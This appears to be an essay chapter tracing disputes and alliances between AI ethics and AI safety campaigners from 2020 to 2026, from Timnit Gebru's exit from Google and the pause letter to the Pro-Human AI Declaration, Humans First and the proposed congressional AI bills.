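In its letter resigning from the Partnership on AI, Access Now wrote that civil society's role was shrinking and that the partnership had not changed how member companies behaved. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other technologies that enable mass surveillance. The members' views were so far apart that their joint publications were of little use to an organisation seeking such a ban. VentureBeat (2020) reported that Access Now's leaders thought the partnership was unlikely ever to support one.

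Access Now mentioned the 2020 "global reckoning on racial justice", which followed the police killing of George Floyd, only as a reason to act more urgently. Its dispute was with the companies, over what to do about a technology that some of them sold, and did not involve safety researchers. A coalition that needs the consent of the companies it hopes to restrain will struggle to demand a ban on their products.

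### Timnit Gebru's exit from Google

Race was much more prominent in the next split. By 2020 Gebru was leading Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. During the Black Lives Matter protests that summer, a colleague praised a new text-generation system on an internal mailing list. Gebru pointed to a warning that such systems sometimes produced racist and sexist language. When others carried on without mentioning her comment, she accused them of ignoring her, and a heated argument about racism and sexism at work followed. One Google researcher told Simonite that the episode made some people avoid Gebru, or certain technical subjects, for fear of being drawn into similar arguments. Gebru thought the exchange had been productive.

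That September, Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender began writing "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Mitchell and others. The paper surveyed the known problems of large language models, including their energy use and the difficulty of finding biases in huge collections of web text. In November a Google executive told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the names of Google staff off it. Gebru replied that she would remove her own name if the company disclosed who had reviewed the paper and how, and that she would otherwise leave at a later date. She also emailed an internal list for women, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". The executive replied that her employment would end sooner than she had proposed. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

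Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, said the paper was not good enough, partly because one section left out recent work on making models use less energy. Many AI researchers were not convinced, since authors normally fix missing citations by revising. Gebru blamed racism, sexism and censorship, and other critics thought Google was protecting a technology it hoped to sell. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell too, alleging that she had taken confidential documents. Mitchell's lawyers said she lost her job after raising concerns about race and gender equity.

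The break was between ethics researchers and Google. The organisers of the main conference on fairness in computing removed the company as a sponsor. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI, turned down a $60,000 Google grant. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, left after 14 years.

The argument over race probably made managers less willing to negotiate with Gebru, but race was also part of her research, because the paper dealt with bias in language models. Researchers of many kinds could have shared a grievance about company interference in their work. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained that company lawyers had altered a different paper on language models, playing down the problems it reported. Researchers could have campaigned together to protect their independence without agreeing about the risk of human extinction.

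### The case against effective altruism

Gebru had doubts about AI safety before her dispute with Google. In 2016, after counting only six other Black people among about 8,500 attendees at a leading AI conference, she wrote that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" but about an insular profession whose technology would benefit a few people and harm many.

In November 2022 she turned this into an attack on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Many of its members considered preventing an AI catastrophe one of the most important things anyone could do. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors, had just gone bankrupt.

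In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Wired, 2022), Gebru mainly objected that funding determined research priorities. Billionaires paid for institutes, courses and student recruitment at elite universities. Bankman-Fried's charity was sponsoring a safety workshop that offered $100,000 in prizes for papers. She added that the donors were making AI more dangerous. Several had backed OpenAI, whose release of GPT-3 had set off a race to build larger models, and Anthropic, which raised $704 million in 2021.

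Gebru also objected to effective altruism's ideas and to its membership, which she called overwhelmingly white and male. She and the philosopher Émile Torres later grouped it with several older movements under the acronym TESCREAL. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, presents their argument that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at almost any task, has roots in eugenics.

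When the Wired article was reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought Gebru was wrong to say that donors' financial interests had captured the research, but added that the best way to disprove it would be to work on the harms she had raised. Another dismissed such articles as "bad-faith hit-pieces" written in the language of "wokeism". These are only a few comments, but they show that some people on the safety side also used the vocabulary of American party politics.

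Gebru's strongest argument is about money, because a few rich donors can steer a small field without giving orders. It also applies to AI ethics, since Google and Microsoft sponsored the early meetings on algorithmic fairness. The argument about eugenics is a weaker reason to refuse cooperation, because a law that makes companies pay for the harm they cause works the same way whatever its supporters believe about the distant future. Still, an ethics group could reasonably fear lending its reputation to donors who had also invested in the companies it criticised.

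### The pause letter and the reply

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, and Elon Musk was among the first to sign. His foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

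The Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in its first footnote as evidence of the risks. On 31 March, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) rejected the letter, saying that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed its good recommendations. The statement blamed longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, and called it a dangerous ideology that ignored current harms from worker exploitation, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Mitchell, one of the paper's four listed authors, told Reuters that the letter promoted a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

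The two texts were much closer on remedies than this exchange suggests.

| Subject | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | Systems to distinguish it from real media | Always make clear when people encounter it |
| Responsibility | Liability for harm caused by AI | Builders accountable for what their products generate |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent audits and certification | Companies disclose training data and model designs |
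| Who decides | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Not tech leaders, nor academics who depend on their money; affected people should have a say |
| Larger models | Pause of at least six months | No endorsement of a pause; regulate what companies choose to build |

The groups in the pure-food campaign had worked together for different reasons, and these demands might have supported a similar alliance. But Gebru and her co-authors considered the letter's language harmful in itself. In their view, calling software a "digital mind" encourages people to trust it too much and shifts responsibility from its makers to the machine. Signing a letter that opened with "human-competitive intelligence" would have meant spreading an idea they were campaigning against. Advances in AI have since made such intelligence hard to dismiss as hypothetical, but their point about responsibility does not depend on how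 capable the systems are.

The letter's drafting made matters worse. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that Future of Life Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. Everyone else first saw it when asked to sign. A footnote in the letter listed eugenics, along with human cloning, among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused. Gebru and colleagues answered that eugenics was a real harm that continues today. An ethics researcher who had read a draft would probably have caught this.

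The institute replied to its critics that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive challenges". It acknowledged discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for controls on autonomous weapons, which showed that it had worked on present harms before anyone criticised the letter. But it gave these answers after the dispute had started, and the letter's emphasis was on losing control of civilisation.

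### The extinction statement

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a much shorter text. Its single sentence began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

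The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called the signatories a "historic coalition". They were an event coalition at most, since they had no organisation and no demand beyond treating the risk as a priority. The center kept the statement to one sentence to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show them how many others shared it. Because the statement named no causes or remedies, it could attract people who would have disagreed about a pause.

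The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" in the press release, but the statement did not include them. Marian Croak, the Google executive who took over the company's responsible AI teams after Gebru's departure, signed the statement. The center's list of notable signatories includes none of the four people who had answered the pause letter.

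The chief executives' signatures made many on the ethics side suspicious. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, had told The Verge after a Senate hearing that industry figures "position accountability right out into the future" by talking about AGI. The heads of the laboratories could sign the statement without changing anything they were doing, much as members of Congress had voted for a nuclear freeze and then funded new missiles. The safety campaigners' prominent new supporters were the people whose power the ethics groups most wanted to limit.

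### Joint work on licensing

Encode Justice, a youth organisation of nearly 900 members, had less trouble working with the Future of Life Institute. In October 2023 the two groups jointly urged congressional leaders, in *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, to reject "the false choice" between today's harms and tomorrow's threats. They supported a federal licensing system similar to one that the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley had proposed. Independent evaluators would test models for bias and discrimination as well as for loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Developers would have to show that an advanced system was fair and safe before releasing it.

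Unlike the pause letter, this proposal covered both sets of concerns in the same procedure. Lawfare published a similar argument that rules for immediate harms could prepare the way for regulating more advanced AI, for example by requiring governments to screen models before release.

Congress did not adopt the licensing system, and the letter could not bring in ethics groups that distrusted licensing. West feared "some sort of superficial checkbox exercise", in which companies would collect a licence, carry on as before and escape liability. She objected to the remedy, and would have done so even if effective altruism had never existed. The letter did provide a text that people with both concerns could sign, seven months after the quarrel over the pause. But it joined only two organisations, and the institute's next partners were not necessarily from the ethics side.

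### Project Nimbus and the 2024 firings

The war in Gaza revived the protests at Google. Since 2021 Google and Amazon had shared a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI services. In April 2024 a group of workers called No Tech for Apartheid held sit-ins at Google offices. Police arrested nine employees, and Google fired 28, according to Axios' *Google fires 28 employees over protest of cloud contract with Israel* (2024).

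Google said it fired the employees because protesters had physically impeded colleagues' work and kept them out of its facilities. It also said the contract was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. No Tech for Apartheid (2024) called the firings retaliation and said that some of those dismissed had not taken part in the sit-ins. Former employees filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board. HR Dive also cited a report in The Intercept that at least two Israeli state weapons manufacturers had to buy any cloud services they needed from Google and Amazon.

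The day after the firings, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the company was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics" (Pichai, *Building for our AI future*). A company with a contract in the conflict cannot keep out of it just by telling employees not to discuss it, though Pichai's statement resembles a neutrality rule and most employers would want some limit on sit-ins. For the protesters, Gaza raised the question of what their own work was for, as drone warfare had in 2018.

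Google gave in to employee protests over Project Maven but not over Project Nimbus. The two protests used different tactics, since most of the Maven protesters had only signed a letter, and they made different demands. In the 2018 letter, employees asked for a general policy on weapons, which people could support whatever they thought of a particular war. In 2024, protesters asked Google to stop serving one government during a war that divided its staff and the public. That probably made it harder for safety organisations with politically mixed supporters to join. As with Maven, however, the working relationship that broke down was between Google and its employees.

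### How far apart the researchers were

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to try to measure how separate the two groups were. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and compared the result with networks in which they had shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

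Of the co-author links, 83.1% joined authors of the same type. A path of up to five links connected a safety author to an ethics author in 16.9% of pairs, against 21.5% in the shuffled networks, so such a path was only about a fifth less likely than chance would predict.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics groups, which they take as a sign that contact depends on a few brokers. This is weak evidence, because the share was still 52.9% with shuffled labels. Most research fields have a few prolific people who connect everyone else, so the result reveals little about safety and ethics in particular. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had published work matching keywords from both lists. Matching keywords don't show that people knew each other, but a large group knew something of both subjects.

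The network covers only conference papers. It also combines six years of them, so it cannot show whether the gap widened after the pause letter. Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship rather than citations because citations are an imperfect guide to how people received a work. For example, a citation count would have recorded the letter's footnote to "Stochastic Parrots" as a link.

Outside politics made the split between AI ethics and AI safety harder to repair, but did not start it. Gebru was dismissing fears of a machine takeover in 2016, before the disputes at Google and the collapse of FTX, and the two camps would have disagreed about which harms deserved attention first without either event. Campaigners can trade one demand for another, as Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute did, but people who see a potential partner's donors and philosophy as part of the danger have little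 to trade.

Nobody was responsible for bringing AI ethics and AI safety groups together. The anti-nuclear organisations Gensuikyo and SANE had boards whose members could argue, vote and leave, while ethics and safety groups mostly answered one another in public statements. Researchers who had published in both fields could introduce people, but they could not commit an organisation to a shared demand or show critics a letter before its release.

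## Left-right alliances on AI, 2025–2026

The Future of Life Institute released its 2023 pause letter without showing a draft to the ethics researchers whose paper it cited. By 2025 the institute was recruiting well beyond AI research, among conservative broadcasters, unions and churches. To bring these groups together, it asked people to sign a one-sentence statement in October 2025. In March 2026 it published a declaration of 33 principles that it had negotiated beforehand with many of the signers.

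### One conditional demand

The Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing AI vastly more capable than people until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable, and until there was "strong public buy-in". The signers Transformer listed included the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Paolo Benanti, the Pope's adviser on AI. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter, also signed. The week before, David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", so the conservative signers were at odds with the administration from the start.

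In a poll released with the statement, 30% of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it could be safe and controlled. People in both groups could sign the statement because it set conditions for lifting the ban without predicting whether anyone would meet them. Their disagreement would matter only if scientists began to agree that superintelligence was controllable.

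The statement did not give a legal definition of superintelligence or explain how to enforce a ban abroad. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who chairs the institute, wrote that the loose wording was deliberate. He wanted to build the political will for a ban first and leave the definitions to experts and legislators. That makes it easier to recruit signers, but it postpones the arguments most likely to divide them.

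### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark also used the 2025 statement to separate people in AI safety who had previously signed the same texts. He described one camp as thinking that superintelligence is inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first and safely, and the other as thinking that nobody should race to build it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the 2023 extinction statement, which was compatible with either view. Tegmark offered the 2025 statement to the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed.

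A neutrality rule could not have contained this dispute because it was about the core demand. Unlike a climate group that declines to take a position on Gaza, a campaign to prohibit superintelligence has to take a position on building it. The argument for building superintelligence first resembles the one Japanese Communists made in 1961, when they campaigned against nuclear weapons but excused tests by the country they trusted.

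People in the first camp can answer that a ban binding only careful developers would leave the technology to careless ones. Tegmark, who belongs to the second camp, probably drew the line between the camps too sharply when he associated the first with voluntary commitments and the second with binding standards. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in AI development, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026). In an informal poll of effective altruists that drew 39 votes, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted some kind of pause immediately, and 21% wanted a pause if a particular threshold was crossed. Only 5% wanted a safe American laboratory to speed up. One critic replied that no large donors had voted, so the poll was weak evidence of where the movement's money would go.

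### Negotiating the declaration

For its second text, the institute held several workshops, including a trial meeting in Manhattan, and then hosted about 90 people at a hotel in New Orleans. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reported for The Verge that guests did not know who else was coming until they entered the room. They included union officials, supporters of Senator Bernie Sanders, church leaders and Trump allies. Nguyen dates the meeting to early January, but the Future of Life Institute's page for attendees, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), gives 26 to 28 January.

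The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that companies' views tended to dominate such meetings because of their size and money. Access Now made a related complaint when it left the Partnership on AI in 2020.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains something for each kind of member. Safety groups got the prohibition on superintelligence, now one principle among many, as well as off-switches and independent review of highly autonomous systems. Churches and family organisations got protection for children and "faith communities", and a rule against legal personhood for AI. Unions and progressives got principles against monopolies and bailouts, and a commitment to share the gains widely. Companies would be liable for defects and inadequate safety controls, and some executives could face criminal penalties.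 AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports 34 principles. The New Orleans draft lists the principle on honesty about a system's capabilities twice, which probably explains why AFP's count differs from the declaration's.

Joe Allen, a conservative writer who had worked on Bannon's programme *War Room*, was surprised at how quickly the group agreed. Even the least popular of the 33 principles had the approval of 94% of attendees. Many attendees may still have disliked something in the text, though the share who accepted every principle is unknown. If exactly 94% approved each principle and objections to different principles were unrelated, only about 13% would accept all 33 (0.94 to the power of 33). If the same people objected every time, 94% would accept them all.

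Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* could join despite their disagreements because they endorsed only "the spirit" of its principles. The institute issued the preamble, which attacks a "race to replace" humans, in its own name, so signers did not have to adopt its rhetoric.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate entity from the union federation, signed the declaration and attached a supplementary statement. In it, the institute argued that work is essential to human dignity and that nobody should concede that AI adoption is inevitable. It also listed the policies it wanted, starting with stronger labour rights and collective bargaining, which the declaration does not mention. Such a supplement lets a member state publicly what it thinks is missing without reopening the text for everyone else.

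Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the declaration but could not attend the meeting. She thought legislators could resist a teachers' union worried about child safety, but would be more nervous if other unions, churches and some of the union's political opponents joined it. Javorsky kept hearing another argument for setting old quarrels aside, which was that if AI goes wrong, "we will not have the luxury of debating all of those other issues". This is the strongest case for a neutrality rule, but it holds only if the shared danger is more serious than the issues people agree not to raise.

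### What the declaration left out

Allen recalled quick agreement in New Orleans that AI alone should not control lethal autonomous weapons. The declaration's only clause on weapons is narrower and rules out systems designed to be able to control weapons of mass destruction. Its general demand for human control could cover other weapons, but signers may disagree about how far it extends.

The declaration also has no principle on discrimination, a central concern of AI ethics researchers. In July 2026 The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 organisations, urged a House Democratic commission to support mandatory bias testing. It also wanted Congress to write into law liability for disparate impact, which covers practices that disadvantage a group even unintentionally. Including that demand would probably have lost the declaration some of its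 conservative support.

Staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the conservative Heritage Foundation were on the New Orleans guest list. The institute's announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), names none of the three organisations as a supporter. This is not evidence that they refused, because the announcement named only some of the supporters, and employees can attend a meeting without authority to commit their organisation.

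EPIC did join a separate joint statement hosted by the AI Now Institute, as did DAIR, the institute Timnit Gebru founded, and the education fund of Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group. Demand Progress also sent an adviser to New Orleans. The adviser's entry in the guest list describes the tension between AI ethics and AI safety as "counterproductive" for both. Meredith Whittaker, who left Google after clashing with managers over Project Maven, signed the declaration. The old divide between the two fields had become easier to cross, although some ethics groups still worked through their own statements.

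### War with Iran and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The declaration appeared on 4 March 2026, days after the United States killed Iran's supreme leader using tools powered by Anthropic's AI, as Nguyen reported. Anthropic had also been fighting the Pentagon over whether the military could use its AI in lethal weapons without human oversight. OpenAI then won its own Pentagon contract. Protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*.

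Signers could disagree about both disputes. They could want people to control weapons whatever they thought of the war, and support Anthropic's position on oversight without defending the company, whose industry they wanted to restrain. After the killing, Alan Minsky, who runs Progressive Democrats of America, told Nguyen that he expected no political opposition to the declaration from left or right.

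Minsky was speaking around the time of the launch, too early to judge. Later signature counts make a large exodus unlikely. The announcement named about a dozen individual endorsers and mentioned "over 100 others". By December 2026 the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* website listed 908 people and 313 organisations. One signer was Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to run Microsoft's AI division, although the institute had kept the industry out of the drafting. The total could have risen despite a few departures, and it does not show which signers have stopped taking part. Nguyen names nobody who left or objected over Iran or the Pentagon, but she was reporting on the launch.

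### Humans First divides by party

A smaller organisation, Humans First, tried to bring the American left and right together under one name but gave up within months. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 extinction statement, incubated the group and lent it money. Two people from the center incorporated it in January 2026. The group had left and right wings from the beginning, each with its own organiser.

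The left side of the alliance was led by Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, and the right side by Amy Kremer, a founder of Women for Trump. Kremer had helped organise the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021 that preceded the attack on the Capitol, though she did not take part in the attack. Their main campaign asked politicians to refuse donations from large AI companies and their investors.

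NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes a March meeting of about 75 people in a Manhattan church, from Trump supporters to progressive environmentalists. During the meeting, Sacks shared an essay accusing Humans First of being a front set up by effective altruists to win over conservatives. His post received more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk called the essay "troubling". Allen, by then a senior fellow at Humans First, denied that anyone had used him.

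A month after the meeting, Humans First announced that it would become a conservative organisation led by Kremer, with an "America First" AI policy. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said that the original plan was a great idea in theory, but that left and right had different vocabularies and ways of working. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* quotes a more direct explanation, that one side disliked Trump, the other would never have wanted Harris, and organisers could achieve nothing unless their own supporters trusted them.

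Transformer thinks that the attacks on the group's funding also played a significant part. It disclosed that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, had also given the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million, so its judgement deserves some caution. But the two explanations are compatible, because Kremer needed the trust of Trump supporters and was therefore vulnerable to any claim that she was working for the other side. The unions that left the Washington protests in 2001 had faced a similar problem, because being associated with other members had become harmful even though they still agreed about the World Bank.

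The two wings split over party loyalty, not over a war or what to do about AI. Heaney and Rojas had found that party loyalty was stronger than commitment to the antiwar movement. Letting the wings use different language was not enough while they shared a name and a funding source.

Allen quit over the group's left-right split. The left wing began forming its own organisation, and McCoy, who helped with the separation, then quit too. The rebranding did not satisfy the group's conservative critics. Nathan Leamer, who co-leads the advocacy arm of a political fund backed by AI investors, called Kremer good at "storming buildings and rallying people to extreme causes".

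The group had avoided some subjects before it split. Spitfire News reported that Kremer and other members went to the Florida House speaker's office to demand a vote on a bill that would require parental permission for children to use companion chatbots. The bill's opponents include people who object to online age checks. Organisers mentioned the bill to the largely liberal audience in Manhattan only briefly, in answer to questions. This postponed a quarrel but left the audience knowing little about what the other wing was doing.

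Another split among AI protesters was over tactics rather than party. UnHerd reports that PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, does not allow civil resistance and direct action. Two activists who met through PauseAI wanted to use those methods, and their plans led to a new group, Stop AI. A rule against direct action protects an organisation from association with its most confrontational supporters, but it does not help the organisation handle members' disagreements about a war or a president.

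### The conservative letter to Trump

On 18 May 2026 Humans First published a letter asking Trump to require safety tests and government approval for the most powerful AI models before their release. More than 60 of his supporters signed, including Bannon. According to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, they argued that because the government controls nuclear material and certifies aircraft, it should also examine models that could help someone design a biological weapon or break into critical infrastructure. They also argued that companies could not police themselves, and said some had discussed selling their best systems to countries with different values.

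Many progressives could have accepted these demands, but the letter left progressives out because it was meant to persuade Trump. Transformer notes that Trump tends to distrust groups that are friendly with Democrats, and Kremer believed that he could "be moved on issues". The next day, the Institute for Family Studies' *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI?* (2026) argued that an AI safety movement among Trump's supporters was close to overtaking the technology investors in his White House.

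The wider alliance continued despite the separate lobbying. The conservative letter's signatories included Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, which had signed the declaration. In September, 28 organisations of differing ideologies jointly asked the White House to publish its AI framework, according to ARI's *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework* (2026).

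Separate lobbying has a drawback, however, because Trump could have satisfied the conservatives with an executive order and offered nothing to unions or civil rights groups. Allies who negotiate separately need some understanding about which offers they will refuse, and neither the letter nor the declaration contains one.

### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at the Future of Life Institute's "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on 15 September 2026. Sanders called Trump's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing" and wanted him to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI development. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology altogether. Both attacked the power of the AI companies (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, Axios).

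The dispute over China was partly a dispute about AI itself, because anyone who wants to prohibit superintelligence has to explain how to stop other countries from building it. Sanders proposed to do this through an agreement, while Bannon proposed denying China the means to build it. Isolating China could make an agreement harder to reach. The 2025 statement had let them postpone this question. They could still work together on domestic rules, but they could not jointly advise a president on what to offer Beijing.

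The objection to the event itself came from the left. *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026), published by the Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site, accused Sanders, Weingarten and AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler of legitimising the far right. It noted that Tegmark, the host, had introduced Sanders and Bannon in nearly identical terms. Another speaker, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, had promised to deport immigrants by planes, trains "or starships". On this view, opposing AI companies does not excuse appearing beside people who threaten immigrants and deny election results.

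The critic was not a member of the coalition, but some potential supporters had similar doubts. In July, Humans First co-hosted a protest against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey. Beforehand, some progressives emailed the local organiser, Renee Spaziani, worried that the group also stood for white nationalism, war and ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Spaziani preferred to keep the attention on the data centre. More than 30 people with mixed politics came, and most of those who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Some progressives may have stayed away, but Transformer does not report that any organisation withdrew.

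Unions could reply that Shuler and Weingarten still opposed Trump on other subjects, and that signing a text on AI did not commit them to Blackburn's immigration policy. But sharing a stage goes further than signing a text, because a photograph of the speakers together does not show the reservations that the AFL-CIO Tech Institute had attached to its signature.

The conservatives were also taking a risk, because they were opposing Trump's policy. On 14 September, the day before Bannon spoke, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Bannon kept speaking out after the "hoax" remark, and Humans First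 had already been challenging Republicans over data centres. In Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), Humans First's spokesman, Chris Barron, told Republicans to "get their heads out of the sand". But neither Bannon nor Humans First turned against Trump. They could blame his advisers and the companies' money, and so oppose the policy without leaving his movement.

### State laws and campaign money

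A federal override of state AI laws seems to have given the two sides of the alliance something to oppose together, though it might have divided them, since conservatives often favour lighter regulation. In December 2025 civil rights organisations condemned an executive order against state AI rules, according to the Lawyers' Committee (2025). The conservative Institute for Family Studies had also campaigned against limits on state laws. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued for leaving safety mainly to the companies, saying hasty rules would let China win. The declaration does not mention state laws, so signers who favoured an override could have stayed without contradicting it.

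At the September assembly, organisers also launched the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations and is preparing for the state legislative sessions in January. It has a chief executive, an executive director and several lines of work, so it is closer to a lasting coalition than the declaration's signers are. It also aims to help "middle powers", countries other than the United States and China, coordinate on AI. Members who support an "America First" policy could object to that, although nothing in its public description suggests that any have. The assembly also announced a campaign to "freeze AI", with a national walkout planned for 20 October.

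Both wings attacked the AI companies' political spending. Technology companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, retained 234 lobbyists on AI policy in six months, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. Sanders urged the companies' chief executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who favoured regulation.

The alliance was also easiest to attack over its funding. Conservative critics traced the Center for AI Safety's money to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had also invested in Anthropic. Kremer said that Moskovitz had not given to the center for several years and that she had taken nothing from him, but that summer Humans First still had not repaid its loan from the center. The World Socialist Web Site made a similar complaint from the left, noting that the Future of Life Institute had received $10 million from Musk and about $665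 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin. These donations do not show that anyone bought the campaigners' opinions. But a coalition that campaigns against rich donors will face questions about its own, and it helps to publish the answers before critics ask.

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The Future of Life Institute, the alliance's largest organiser, is a charity and could not campaign for candidates, so it did not have to choose between the parties. Transformer judged in its November article *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and those favouring safety did well.

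It is too early to know how the result will affect the alliance. Progressives may trust the new majority to act and stop organising, the way many Democrats left the antiwar movement after 2008. Conservatives may hesitate to help Democrats pass a bill that Trump opposes. But both wings distrusted the AI companies before the election and still have that reason to cooperate.

Democrats are also divided over AI. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) described a choice between attacking technology billionaires and courting innovation. Advocacy groups had already complained that the leaders of the party's new House commission on AI had deep ties to the industry. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed banning data centre construction until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* argued that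 a broad coalition of AI sceptics would be hard to assemble.

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, much as the conservative letter to Trump had asked.

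The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three that Transformer describes as having a Republican backer, and it has just one. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The government could require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start. The provisions on liability and outside oversight are close to principles in the declaration, but the draft omits the prohibition on superintelligence that Bannon and Rice had both signed on to. To become law, it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.
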